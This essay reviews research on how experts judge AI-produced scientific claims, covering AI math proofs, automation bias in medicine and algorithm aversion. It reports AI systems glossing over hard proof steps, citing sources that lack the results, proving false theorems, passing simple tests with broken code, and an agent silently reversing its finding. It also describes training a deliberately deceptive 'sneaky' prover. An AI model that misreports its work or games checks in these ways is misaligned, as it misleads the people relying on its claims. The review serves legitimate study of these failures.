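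Five out of six is a good record, much better than the public models' two out of ten, but people at OpenAI supplied much of the judgment. They picked the best of a few attempts at some problems and asked the model to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented. People who knew the model well and had good reason to avoid embarrassment still missed the one failure. Google's system also seemed to have solved six problems, but a month later experts still disagreed about one of them.

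The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet. They had expected checking to be easier. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Howlett that models would cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury the crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organisers, said, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

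Abouzaid's remark explains much of the difficulty. Someone who uses advanced vocabulary correctly has usually mastered the basics, so a referee reading a colleague's proof skims the basic steps and concentrates on the new idea. A machine-written proof may contain a mistake in a line that no competent person would get wrong, so the referee has to read every line carefully.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 referees. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that the proofs tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones. Some proofs cited "standard arguments" for a key claim, and some cited papers that didn't contain the result they were cited for.

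This style fits the account of training above, because a grader who can check only the routine steps would reward it. But nobody has shown that training on approval caused it. Human authors also write "by standard arguments" when they are tired or unsure, and a model may have learned the phrase from them. A model that can do the routine steps but not the hard one would also produce this pattern, however it was trained.

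Referees often disagreed about these proofs. To get a set with settled verdicts, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) took the 39 solutions from the second round and excluded one system's, on the organisers' advice, because they contained so many errors. Of the roughly 30 that remained, it kept the 16 on which the referees agreed, and 13 of those were flawed. Some of the disagreements may have been about how serious a flaw was, but they still mean that one specialist's approval was weak evidence.

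Models have also given proofs of false statements. *QEDBENCH* (2026) gave models some university-level theorems that contained errors. Several models supplied a proof anyway, and one did all the work needed to show that the statement was false but still asserted that it was true. GPT-5 Pro noticed that one of the theorems was false, then gave a proof of a different false statement. These models are now old, but the incentive to supply a proof remains wherever a user asks for one and rewards getting it. OpenAI made this kind of request in its October prompt, which told its model to produce a full solution even to an open problem.

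### Reports of experiments

Overstatement is harder to catch in other sciences than in mathematics. A proof contains all the evidence for its claim, so a patient reader can find the mistake, but someone reading a report of an experiment can't see what else the author ran and left out.

A team in India and Germany examined each step AI agents took on 619 laboratory chemistry problems, such as identifying the substances in an unknown solution. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 per cent of the tasks and made claims without any evidence in 53 per cent. They changed their answer in response to contrary evidence only 26 per cent of the time. The final answers alone would not have shown a reader these failures. The team did not test the agents with models trained for step-by-step reasoning, which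 may do better.

The chemistry study doesn't show why the agents made unsupported claims. Training on approval is one possible cause, since graders tend to prefer a finding to an admission of failure. Another is that models learn to write from published papers, which report far more successes than failures.

### What good writing is still worth

For most of the history of science, judges had good reason to treat the quality of the writing as evidence of the quality of the work. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao said that a terrible mathematician would also write badly and emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

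Suppose that 80 per cent of sound manuscripts and 20 per cent of unsound ones are well written. Good writing then multiplies the odds that a manuscript is sound by four. If language models raise those figures to 98 and 95 per cent, good writing multiplies the odds by only about 1.03, which is almost no help to an editor.

Good writing can even become a sign of weaker work. This seems to have happened among the manuscripts written with language models that Kusumegi and colleagues studied, where more sophisticated writing went with lower odds of publication. A reversal like this could happen if authors with weak results rely more heavily on the model. If good writing appears in 70 per cent of sound manuscripts and 90 per cent of unsound ones, finding it in a manuscript lowers the odds that the manuscript is sound by about a fifth.

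The same numbers could also reflect false rejections. Publication depends on the judgment of editors and referees, who can be wrong about a paper. If referees have learned to recognise machine-made prose and dislike it, they will reject more of these manuscripts even when the science is as good as anyone else's. We can't tell from the numbers how much of the reversal comes from each cause.

### Rewarding correct answers instead

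Whether training makes wrong claims convincing depends largely on what the developer rewards. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether the final answer is right or the code works. If the reward depends on that check, a convincing mistake gets no reward. For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded some models only for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than those of the models trained on approval.

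Automatic checks can miss errors too. In the programming experiment, the model learned to pass the two simple tests with programs that didn't work. A program that checks only the final answer will also reward a bad argument that happens to reach the right answer. *IMProofBench* (2025) asked the mathematicians who had set its research-level proof problems to classify the models' errors. Logical errors were the most common kind, appearing in 40 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's responses.

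A strict model seems to work better as a grader than the example of the grader with blind spots suggests. In *QED* (2026), one AI system wrote 214 candidate proofs for 18 research projects and another checked them. The checker accepted 17, and specialists then accepted all 17. With only 17 proofs, the true share of bad ones among those accepted could still be as high as 16 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The specialists could also have shared some of the checker's blind spots. Still, if selection had mostly favoured hidden mistakes, careful specialists should have found at least a few.

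Penalties for wrong answers also help. In February, a system lost nothing by submitting ten confident proofs. In First Proof's third round, in October, an incorrect solution could score below zero, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this scoring counts the burden of reading a wrong proof as part of the result. The larger the penalty, the surer a system should be before it answers, as with a company deciding whether to announce a result. Developers could use the same rule in training.

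### Correct claims that fail to convince

Training for correctness alone can leave people doubting right answers. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, rewarding approval had led people to accept wrong answers. The researchers also tried rewarding their reading model for choosing the right answer, whatever explanation it gave. Its accuracy improved, but its explanations were so unconvincing that people often marked themselves as unsure, which the researchers counted as not accepting the answer.

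Something similar may be happening with frontier AI systems. In the October round, First Proof (2026) found that the best system solved nine of the ten problems, yet the referees gave a third of its responses a negative average score for exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. The referees scored correctness and exposition separately (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026), so bad writing did not have to count against a correct proof. A busy journal editor doesn't separate the two, and Melissa Lee's colleague would have thrown out one of OpenAI's October manuscripts because he couldn't follow it.

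Semmelweis was right, but the weak comparison in Hebra's editorial gave critics a fair objection, which helped them dismiss his claim. A model trained only to be right could have the same problem with every claim it makes. Unlike Semmelweis's colleagues, though, the model's developer can train it to explain itself better.

It is hard to reward clear explanations without also rewarding convincing mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. They found that training a model only for correct answers could make its solutions harder to check, so they added a smaller, weaker model as a checker and trained the stronger one to play two roles. They rewarded the stronger model for correct solutions that convinced the checker when it played the helpful role, and for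 wrong solutions that convinced the checker when it played the "sneaky" role. They then trained the checker on both kinds of solution, so that it saw the mistakes most likely to fool it.

Although a weaker model stood in for human judges during training, the effects carried over to people with limited time. As training went on, they became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method therefore produces a skilled deceiver as well as a clear explainer, and its safety depends on the developer releasing only the explainer.

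The method also needs problems whose answers the developer already knows, since otherwise nobody can tell which convincing solutions to reward. Developers hope that habits of clear explanation learned on these problems will carry over to new science. That is plausible for a long but conventional proof, but less so for one that depends on an idea the weaker checker can't follow, because training would push the model towards arguments the checker already understands. The model would get no reward for a correct but unfamiliar argument, which the checker would reject much as American geologists rejected continental drift.

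## When experts follow wrong AI advice

Experts can accept a wrong claim without finding it convincing, because checking it didn't seem worth the trouble. Automation bias, the habit of following a machine without enough checking, doesn't require a persuasive argument and can arise from a single number on a screen. Most of the experiments on experts come from medicine, where software has supplied such numbers for years.

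### Why the checking stops

Suppose it takes an expert 20 hours to check a claim, the check catches nine out of ten errors, and each error that gets through wastes 400 hours of later work. Checking saves time overall when

error rate × 0.9 × 400 > 20

which means when more than about 5.6 per cent of the claims are wrong. If a system gets 10 per cent of its claims wrong, experts should check them all, and 10 of the 100 wrong claims in every 1,000 will get through. If its successor gets only 4 per cent wrong, checking no longer pays, and all 40 wrong claims get through. The better system leads to four times as many false acceptances, although the total cost in checking and wasted work falls from 24,000 hours to 16,000.

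Experts who stop checking at that point are acting sensibly rather than out of bias. But other people usually lose most of the 400 hours. If an expert bears only a quarter of the loss, checking saves them time only when more than 22 per cent of the claims are wrong, so they have little reason to check a system that is wrong a fifth of the time.

Habit probably leads people to check less than this calculation would justify. Someone who has checked 50 claims and found nothing wrong will tend to read the next one less carefully and save their attention for work where it makes a difference. In the visual search experiments mentioned earlier, people who rarely saw a target also required more evidence before reporting one. If experts respond to errors in an AI system's claims the same way, they will be more reluctant to call something an error once errors have become rare.

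### Wrong suggestions and missing warnings

The psychologists who named automation bias divided it into two kinds of error, as Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) recount in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. In a commission error, someone gives up a correct judgment because the machine suggests a wrong one. A mathematician who builds on an AI system's false lemma makes this kind of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it, as when an editor overlooks a fatal gap because an AI reviewer listed only misprints.

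Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest on commission errors. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and showed them suggested grades that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists the figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent, and for very experienced ones 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

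These falls compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they include the help from good advice as well as the harm from bad. The radiologists also had reason to think the system was wrong less than 30 per cent of the time, because a system with that error rate would get ten cases in a row right only about 3 per cent of the time. Sánchez points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors and that no patient's treatment depended on these readings. Still, most of the radiologists followed the suggestion even though they had the mammogram in front of them each time.

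Omission errors, in which experts miss something that the AI also missed, can be just as large. In a study also described by Sánchez, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 per cent alone and 39 per cent with the AI. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors.

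Showing that wrong AI advice misled experts requires a comparison with experts who worked without it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) used an AI system as the first reader and a radiologist as the second. In 1,760 readings, the radiologists missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI had also missed. Small, faint tumours are hard for everyone to see, so both readers would have missed some of the same cancers even if neither had influenced the other.

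Experts may still do better with AI than without it. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

### When following the machine pays

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system on the screen. The system was accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true value, because one kind of DNA test requires a sample with at least that percentage of tumour cells.

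In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or 7 per cent, a wrong suggestion overturned an expert's earlier correct judgment. In 29, a right suggestion corrected a wrong judgment. By that count the system did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average distance from the true percentage shrank from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. The two measures can differ because the first records only whether an estimate crosses the 25 per cent line, not how far it moves.

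Some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody repeated the task without AI. But the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The risk of being misled when the AI was wrong must therefore have been higher than 7 per cent.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how much weight the experts gave the AI:

weight = distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)

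Someone who first says 20 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 and settles on 30 gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51. Splitting the difference is a good policy with an independent adviser who is about as accurate as you are. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, though they gave them less weight.

Advice from a more accurate AI helped experts more often than it misled them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers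 to wrong ones.

The table covers the cases in which either the physician or the model was right at first, but not both.

| Case | A source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The sources strongly influenced the physicians and gave some indication of whether the model was right. On questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8 per cent of the time otherwise. By those figures, 143 of the model's 168 right answers had apparent support, but so did 11 of its 24 wrong ones. Apparent support was therefore only about 1.9 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one (the likelihood ratio).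 When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source did.

Chanda and colleagues rightly present this as a safety risk, but by their counts, physicians would have done better if they had adopted every one of the model's answers. The model was right in 87.5 per cent of the 736 decisions, about five percentage points above the physicians' actual accuracy. The physicians caught some of the model's errors but also rejected many of its correct answers.

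If people had followed every answer, nobody would have noticed the 92 that were wrong. People who stop judging may also get worse at it. Sánchez describes a study in Poland of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. They found growths called adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. A change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall, and nobody knows whether the fall lasted.

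### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Doctors follow wrong advice from people too. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy about equally in both cases.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found a difference between AI and human advice, but only in one direction. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which they attributed to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers also had a list showing which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient.

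When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed it gave marks about 1.4 points from the fair one, and those who thought an AI had proposed it gave marks about 1.6 points away. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. Even teachers who thought a colleague had proposed the harsh mark gave marks well below the fair one, which they could have worked out in seconds.

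Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh mark made the AI look competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own mark, and on average they still rated the AI as less able than the colleague. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most teachers also said they didn't want to use AI for grading. Megalokonomou told Dolan, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." Experts who say they distrust AI may therefore still accept its errors.

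The grading result matters most when AI systems review claims instead of making them. An AI reviewer that wrongly calls a proof flawed resembles the harsh grader, and an editor who accepts that verdict rejects a correct proof. So automation bias can lead experts to accept wrong claims and, when the AI is the reviewer, to reject correct ones too.

A widely used model can also mislead many more people than a colleague can, because specialists who consult it separately may all get the same wrong answer.

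### What makes experts check more carefully

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. An endoscopist can look again at a spot the software has marked, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. None of the studies in the review tested this idea directly, though Roy and colleagues cite earlier research in which automation bias grew as verification became more complex. If the pattern holds, automation bias should be especially strong for proofs that take weeks to check.

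Explanations don't reliably stop experts from following wrong AI advice. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the harm.

Time pressure made the pathologists' errors larger but no more frequent. They abandoned correct judgments for wrong suggestions in 7 per cent of assessments, with or without the ten-second limit. When they did, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Referees have weeks, but one with 30 manuscripts to read may feel similar pressure.

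Experience usually helps experts resist wrong AI advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans where the AI had falsely marked aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. However, computer prompts can also make the most skilled readers worse. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which prompts raised the share of cancers found by the least discerning readers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discerning. Experts also have less relevant experience to draw on when a claim is unlike anything before it.

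General training about AI is not enough to stop experts from following wrong advice. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, describes these errors as subtle but within a trained doctor's ability to spot. This group reasoned significantly worse than the other. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average probably understates the effect on those who did. The trial included no untrained physicians, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

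More specific warnings look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians saw ChatGPT's advice on six cases, with errors planted in half of it. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that even a general warning made people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases.

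The traffic light is a second opinion from other machines, so a mistake they all share would get a green light and make the expert less careful.

Another remedy is for experts to decide before seeing the advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Columbia University researchers found physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. In a randomised experiment, trainee teachers were less susceptible to misleading AI advice when they made their own judgment first (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, 2026). But deciding first doesn't always protect experts from wrong advice. Chanda's physicians all wrote down an answer before seeing the model's, yet they abandoned it in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the model was wrong.

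Experts can't simply solve an open problem before reading an AI system's solution, but a mathematician can read only the statement of the theorem first and write down where the difficulty must lie and which known examples could refute it. If the proof then passes over the difficult point in one line, the mathematician will know to stop and check that line. This would help with the First Proof submissions, which tended to be most detailed where the mathematics was easiest.

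### From routine judgments to new science

These experiments used questions with known answers, which experts could often have answered correctly on their own within minutes. Scientific claims are different, perhaps most importantly because they can surprise experts. When a claim contradicts a field's accepted view, the field's experts have in effect already decided against it, because they held that view long before they saw the claim. If an AI system had proposed continental drift in 1912, geologists would have readily looked for mistakes. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, had no opinion about a mammogram until they saw it with a suggestion beside it.

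Experts scrutinise unsurprising claims less than surprising ones, so unsurprising claims can account for most of the errors they accept. Suppose an AI system makes 950 unsurprising claims, of which 2 per cent are wrong, and 50 surprising ones, of which 40 per cent are wrong. Experts check every surprising claim but only a tenth of the others, and they catch 90 per cent of the errors in what they check. They will then accept 2 wrong surprising claims and about 17 wrong unsurprising ones. About nine in ten of the accepted errors are therefore unsurprising claims, even though each surprising claim was 20 times more likely to be wrong.

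None of the experiments above varied how surprising the advice was, so this remains an inference. The harm is also uncertain. A wrong claim that fits what a field already knows may be close to the truth and mislead people only slightly. But other work can depend on it, as when one sign error undermined three of OpenAI's October manuscripts. An error in a headline result goes unnoticed only if all of its many readers miss it, while a routine lemma may have only one reader.

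That one reader may be another AI system, which can also defer to wrong advice. Roy and colleagues asked AI agents yes-or-no questions about medical images, waited for an answer and then supplied a false finding. Claude Opus 5 abandoned 1 of its 13 correct answers when the finding came from a software tool, but 10 of 13 when it was a sentence attributed to a radiologist. In one case the agent had written that the lungs showed no sign of over-inflation. After the false finding, it described over-inflated lungs and cited the image as evidence, without mentioning the change. The study was a small pilot, and the two findings differed in both format and source. Even so, it seems wise to give an AI checker the claim without anyone's verdict on it.

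Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians disagree with an AI system or overrule it, and journals could do the same with their referees. A falling rate could mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped judging its claims. Planting a few known errors among those claims, as the experimenters did, would help distinguish the two. If referees catch most of the planted errors, that suggests they are still judging the claims they agree with. The planted errors would have to be unsurprising, because referees would probably catch surprising ones anyway.

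## When experts discount correct AI work

Experts can also trust a machine too little. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, which they called algorithm aversion. But in 2019 Logg and colleagues reported that in some settings people preferred an algorithm's judgment to a person's, which they called algorithm appreciation. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments, mostly from 2020 to 2026, and concludes that people have neither tendency in general. How much they rely on a machine depends on the task, what they know about its performance and who takes the blame for mistakes.

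### When a lower rating is deserved

Experts are sometimes right to give an AI claim less credit than a human one, because the source of a claim can be evidence of whether it is correct. Suppose half of the claims from a field's human researchers are correct, but only 20 per cent of those from AI systems. A referee reads one of each and finds them equally convincing. If she is nine times as likely to be convinced by a correct claim as by an incorrect one, the human claim has a 90 per cent chance of being correct and the AI claim 69 per cent.

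A deserved discount shrinks as evidence about the claim itself grows. If further checks raise the likelihood ratio to 1,000, the two chances become 99.9 and 99.6 per cent. An expert who has only skimmed an AI system's proof may reasonably trust it less than a colleague's, but one who has checked every step has almost no reason to trust it less.

A label disclosing AI use is informative only if it separates good work from bad, and that depends on who admits to using AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's argument about used cars. Buyers who can't tell sound cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of sound cars stop selling. Similarly, if readers mark down every paper that discloses AI use, careful authors have a reason not to disclose it. The paper concludes that voluntary disclosure won't become a workable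 standard. It recommends that authors say what the AI did at each stage, since helping with a literature review is very different from generating one.

Few authors who use AI disclose it. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. At that rate, a disclosure statement mostly identifies authors who are candid about using AI.

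### Why experts mark down good work

Experts can discount correct AI work because they have seen the system make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose too much trust in an algorithm after seeing it err. If a system has got 98 of 100 claims right, one more error lowers its observed success rate to 97 per cent and should barely change how much someone trusts it. A single error can justify a bigger change if it reveals a fault in the method. Irlenbusch describes forecasting experiments by Filiz and colleagues in which experience and feedback reduced aversion to the algorithm, because people learned how its performance compared with their own.

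People may also hold an AI system to a stricter standard than they hold other people to. Suppose a referee accepts a colleague's claim if it seems at least 80 per cent likely to be correct, but requires 95 per cent for a claim from an AI system. The referee will then accept a claim that seems 90 per cent likely to be correct if it comes from the colleague, but reject the same claim if it comes from the AI. The stricter standard makes sense only if the AI's mistakes do more damage than the colleague's.

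A referee may be sensibly protecting herself when she rejects an AI's correct claim, even though the rejection harms the field. Allen and Choudhury, whose study Irlenbusch describes, found that experienced workers were more averse to algorithms because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. If a colleague's theorem fails, the colleague takes most of the blame, but an AI system can't take any, so more of it may fall on the referee.

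Experts can also resist a correct claim because it threatens their professional standing. Semmelweis's theory implied that doctors had been killing their patients, and a superhuman system's claim can imply that the system is better at the expert's job. Irlenbusch reports that managers often refused to hand hiring decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own ability, and that they handed over more once they saw their own errors. In a study of AI coaching for sales agents, the top-ranked agents were more averse to it than the others. But some apparent aversion to machines is probably reluctance to give up a decision. In one experiment, people underused better-performing agents whether those agents were human or AI.

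Finally, experts may discount correct work because they dislike whoever built the system. Hostility to AI companies has already kept some mathematicians from reading the October manuscripts. Irlenbusch points out that people rarely see an algorithm's data or how its developers tested it, so they judge it partly by the organisation using it. That stops being reasonable once experts have checked the work.

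### What the pooled experiments show

*AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't require attention to someone's individual circumstances. Otherwise, they prefer a person. MIT Sloan notes elsewhere that people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. But patients often want a human doctor to look for skin cancer, even when the software is more accurate.

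The table gives the average preference for AI in standard deviations, and a negative number means people preferred a human. Independent coders rated each task, and the tasks were divided at the median rating.

| AI's perceived capability | Need for individual attention | Average preference for AI | Expected range for 80 per cent of new studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
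| High | High | −0.36 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Low | High | −0.40 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Low | Low | −0.70 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

A theorem needs no individual attention, so judging one belongs in the top or bottom row, depending on how capable experts think the AI is. One of these rows shows the only average preference for AI, and the other shows the strongest aversion. An expert whose opinion of AI is a year out of date may therefore underrate the system and respond with aversion instead of preference. A claim that contradicts the field could have the same effect by making the system look incompetent.

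The rows compare different experiments, though, so changing one expert's opinion might have a smaller effect than the table suggests. The results also vary widely, and the range in the top row implies that nearly three in ten new studies of such tasks would find aversion. Many participants were consumers, patients or job applicants, whose reactions may differ from those of specialists judging work in their own field.

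How people respond to AI output also depends on what they have to do with it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, in which people preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it but showed no significant preference when only evaluating it. A mathematician might likewise admire an AI system's theorem but hesitate to build on it.

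### The same work under a different label

Researchers measure the discount directly by holding the work constant and changing only what judges believe about its source. Irlenbusch describes an experiment in which listeners valued AI-generated music as much as human music until they learned where it came from, and then valued it much less. In another, bidders at art auctions paid about the same on average for works by people and by AI, but people who liked technology paid extra for works they knew to be AI-made, while those hostile to AI strongly preferred human ones. Scientists in a field could be split in the same way, and since a paper usually has only two or three referees, whether it is accepted could depend on which ones it gets.

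Few such experiments have had scientists judge scientific work. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline without source labels. Four senior researchers scored 32 one-page research plans, eight written by people and 24 by AI systems. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. The reviewers guessed the source of each plan before scoring it and were right about three-quarters of the time. A strong prejudice against AI should therefore have given the AI plans a lower average score, unless they were better by enough to offset it.

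In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had 297 people with computer science training edit abstracts for a mock conference, and told some of them whether a person or an AI had written the original. The 159 reviewers who decided which abstracts to accept never learned the source. They accepted 77.3 per cent of the AI abstracts whose editors had known the source and 70.6 per cent of those whose editors had not, a difference that could be due to chance. They accepted about 73 per cent of the human abstracts, whether or not the editors had known the source. The experiment shows that edited AI abstracts can do as well as human ones when reviewers don't know the source, but it didn't test how reviewers would respond if they were told.

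In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 readers with machine-learning expertise to rate abstracts. They told some readers who had written each abstract and asked the others to guess. The table shows average trust on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Who wrote the abstract | Readers had to guess | Readers knew |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| A person, with AI editing | 0.28 | 0.83 |
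| An AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure raised trust even in abstracts written entirely by AI, but their averages support this only for the other two kinds of abstract. Trust in the fully AI-written ones hardly changed. Readers who had to guess the source trusted these slightly more than the human-written ones, while readers who knew the source trusted them less. With so few readers, this reversal may be chance, but it looks more like readers penalizing AI authorship than rewarding honesty about it.

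Readers who had to guess whether abstracts were AI work often described looking for signs of AI, such as stiff phrasing, instead of assessing the research. Akpinar and colleagues think this suspicion lowered their trust. If so, it lowered trust in all the abstracts, since readers trusted those they took for AI work no less than those they took for human work. They recognised only 3 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts. The survey had asked them to guess, so readers of real journals may be less suspicious.

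In the cleanest label experiment, Leysen and colleagues took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and changed only the statement about AI use. Six AI reviewers then rated the different versions. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research did not significantly change the ratings. A statement that AI had done all the work lowered every reviewer's average rating, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points on a ten-point scale.

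Three of the reviewers also gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step. In a simulation where one of these reviewers decided alone, the statement led the reviewer to reject between 8 and 18 of every 100 papers it would otherwise have accepted, beyond those it rejected because of its ordinary inconsistency.

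The reviewers may have been reacting partly to the lack of a statement that the authors took responsibility for the content. Among the statements describing AI use, only the one saying that AI had done all the work left this out. But a reviewer called Jev also responded to brand names, taking off an average of 0.44 points for an unnamed agent, 0.73 if the statement named ChatGPT, and about 0.3 if it named Claude or Gemini.

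Leysen and colleagues argue that a reviewer who doubts an AI agent's work should examine the code and data instead of lowering the score. This is good advice for reviewers who can follow it, but a reviewer who sees only the paper has to judge whether the experiments happened as described. Who ran them is relevant to that judgment, because the AI agents in the chemistry study mentioned earlier often made claims without evidence.

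Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested such a statement by itself on human reviewers. There is some evidence that scientists can like work they know an AI produced. After the AAAI-26 conference provided AI reviews of its submissions, a survey drew 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and organisers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, so people who liked the AI reviews may have been more likely to answer.

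### Scientists judging AI hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. They extracted the central puzzle and background, but not the hypotheses, from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses. Authors each received five of the AI hypotheses for their own paper and rated their novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, as well as how willing they would be to adopt them. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

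Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, although they didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or likely to be true. This is the clearest sign of bias in the study, since two scientists who think equally well of an idea should be about equally willing to use it. But the effect was modest, and an established scientist may have less room for a new project.

Social scientists rated the AI hypotheses as less novel, less feasible and less likely than scientists in other fields did. Bao and colleagues call this scepticism "earned", because they think language models do badly where scholars disagree about how to interpret the evidence. They may be right, given that seniority didn't affect the quality ratings. But they invited people to judge AI ideas, collected no ratings of human ideas for comparison, and didn't test which hypotheses were true. Their data therefore can't show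 whether the scepticism is earned or reflects a dislike of AI shared by a whole field.

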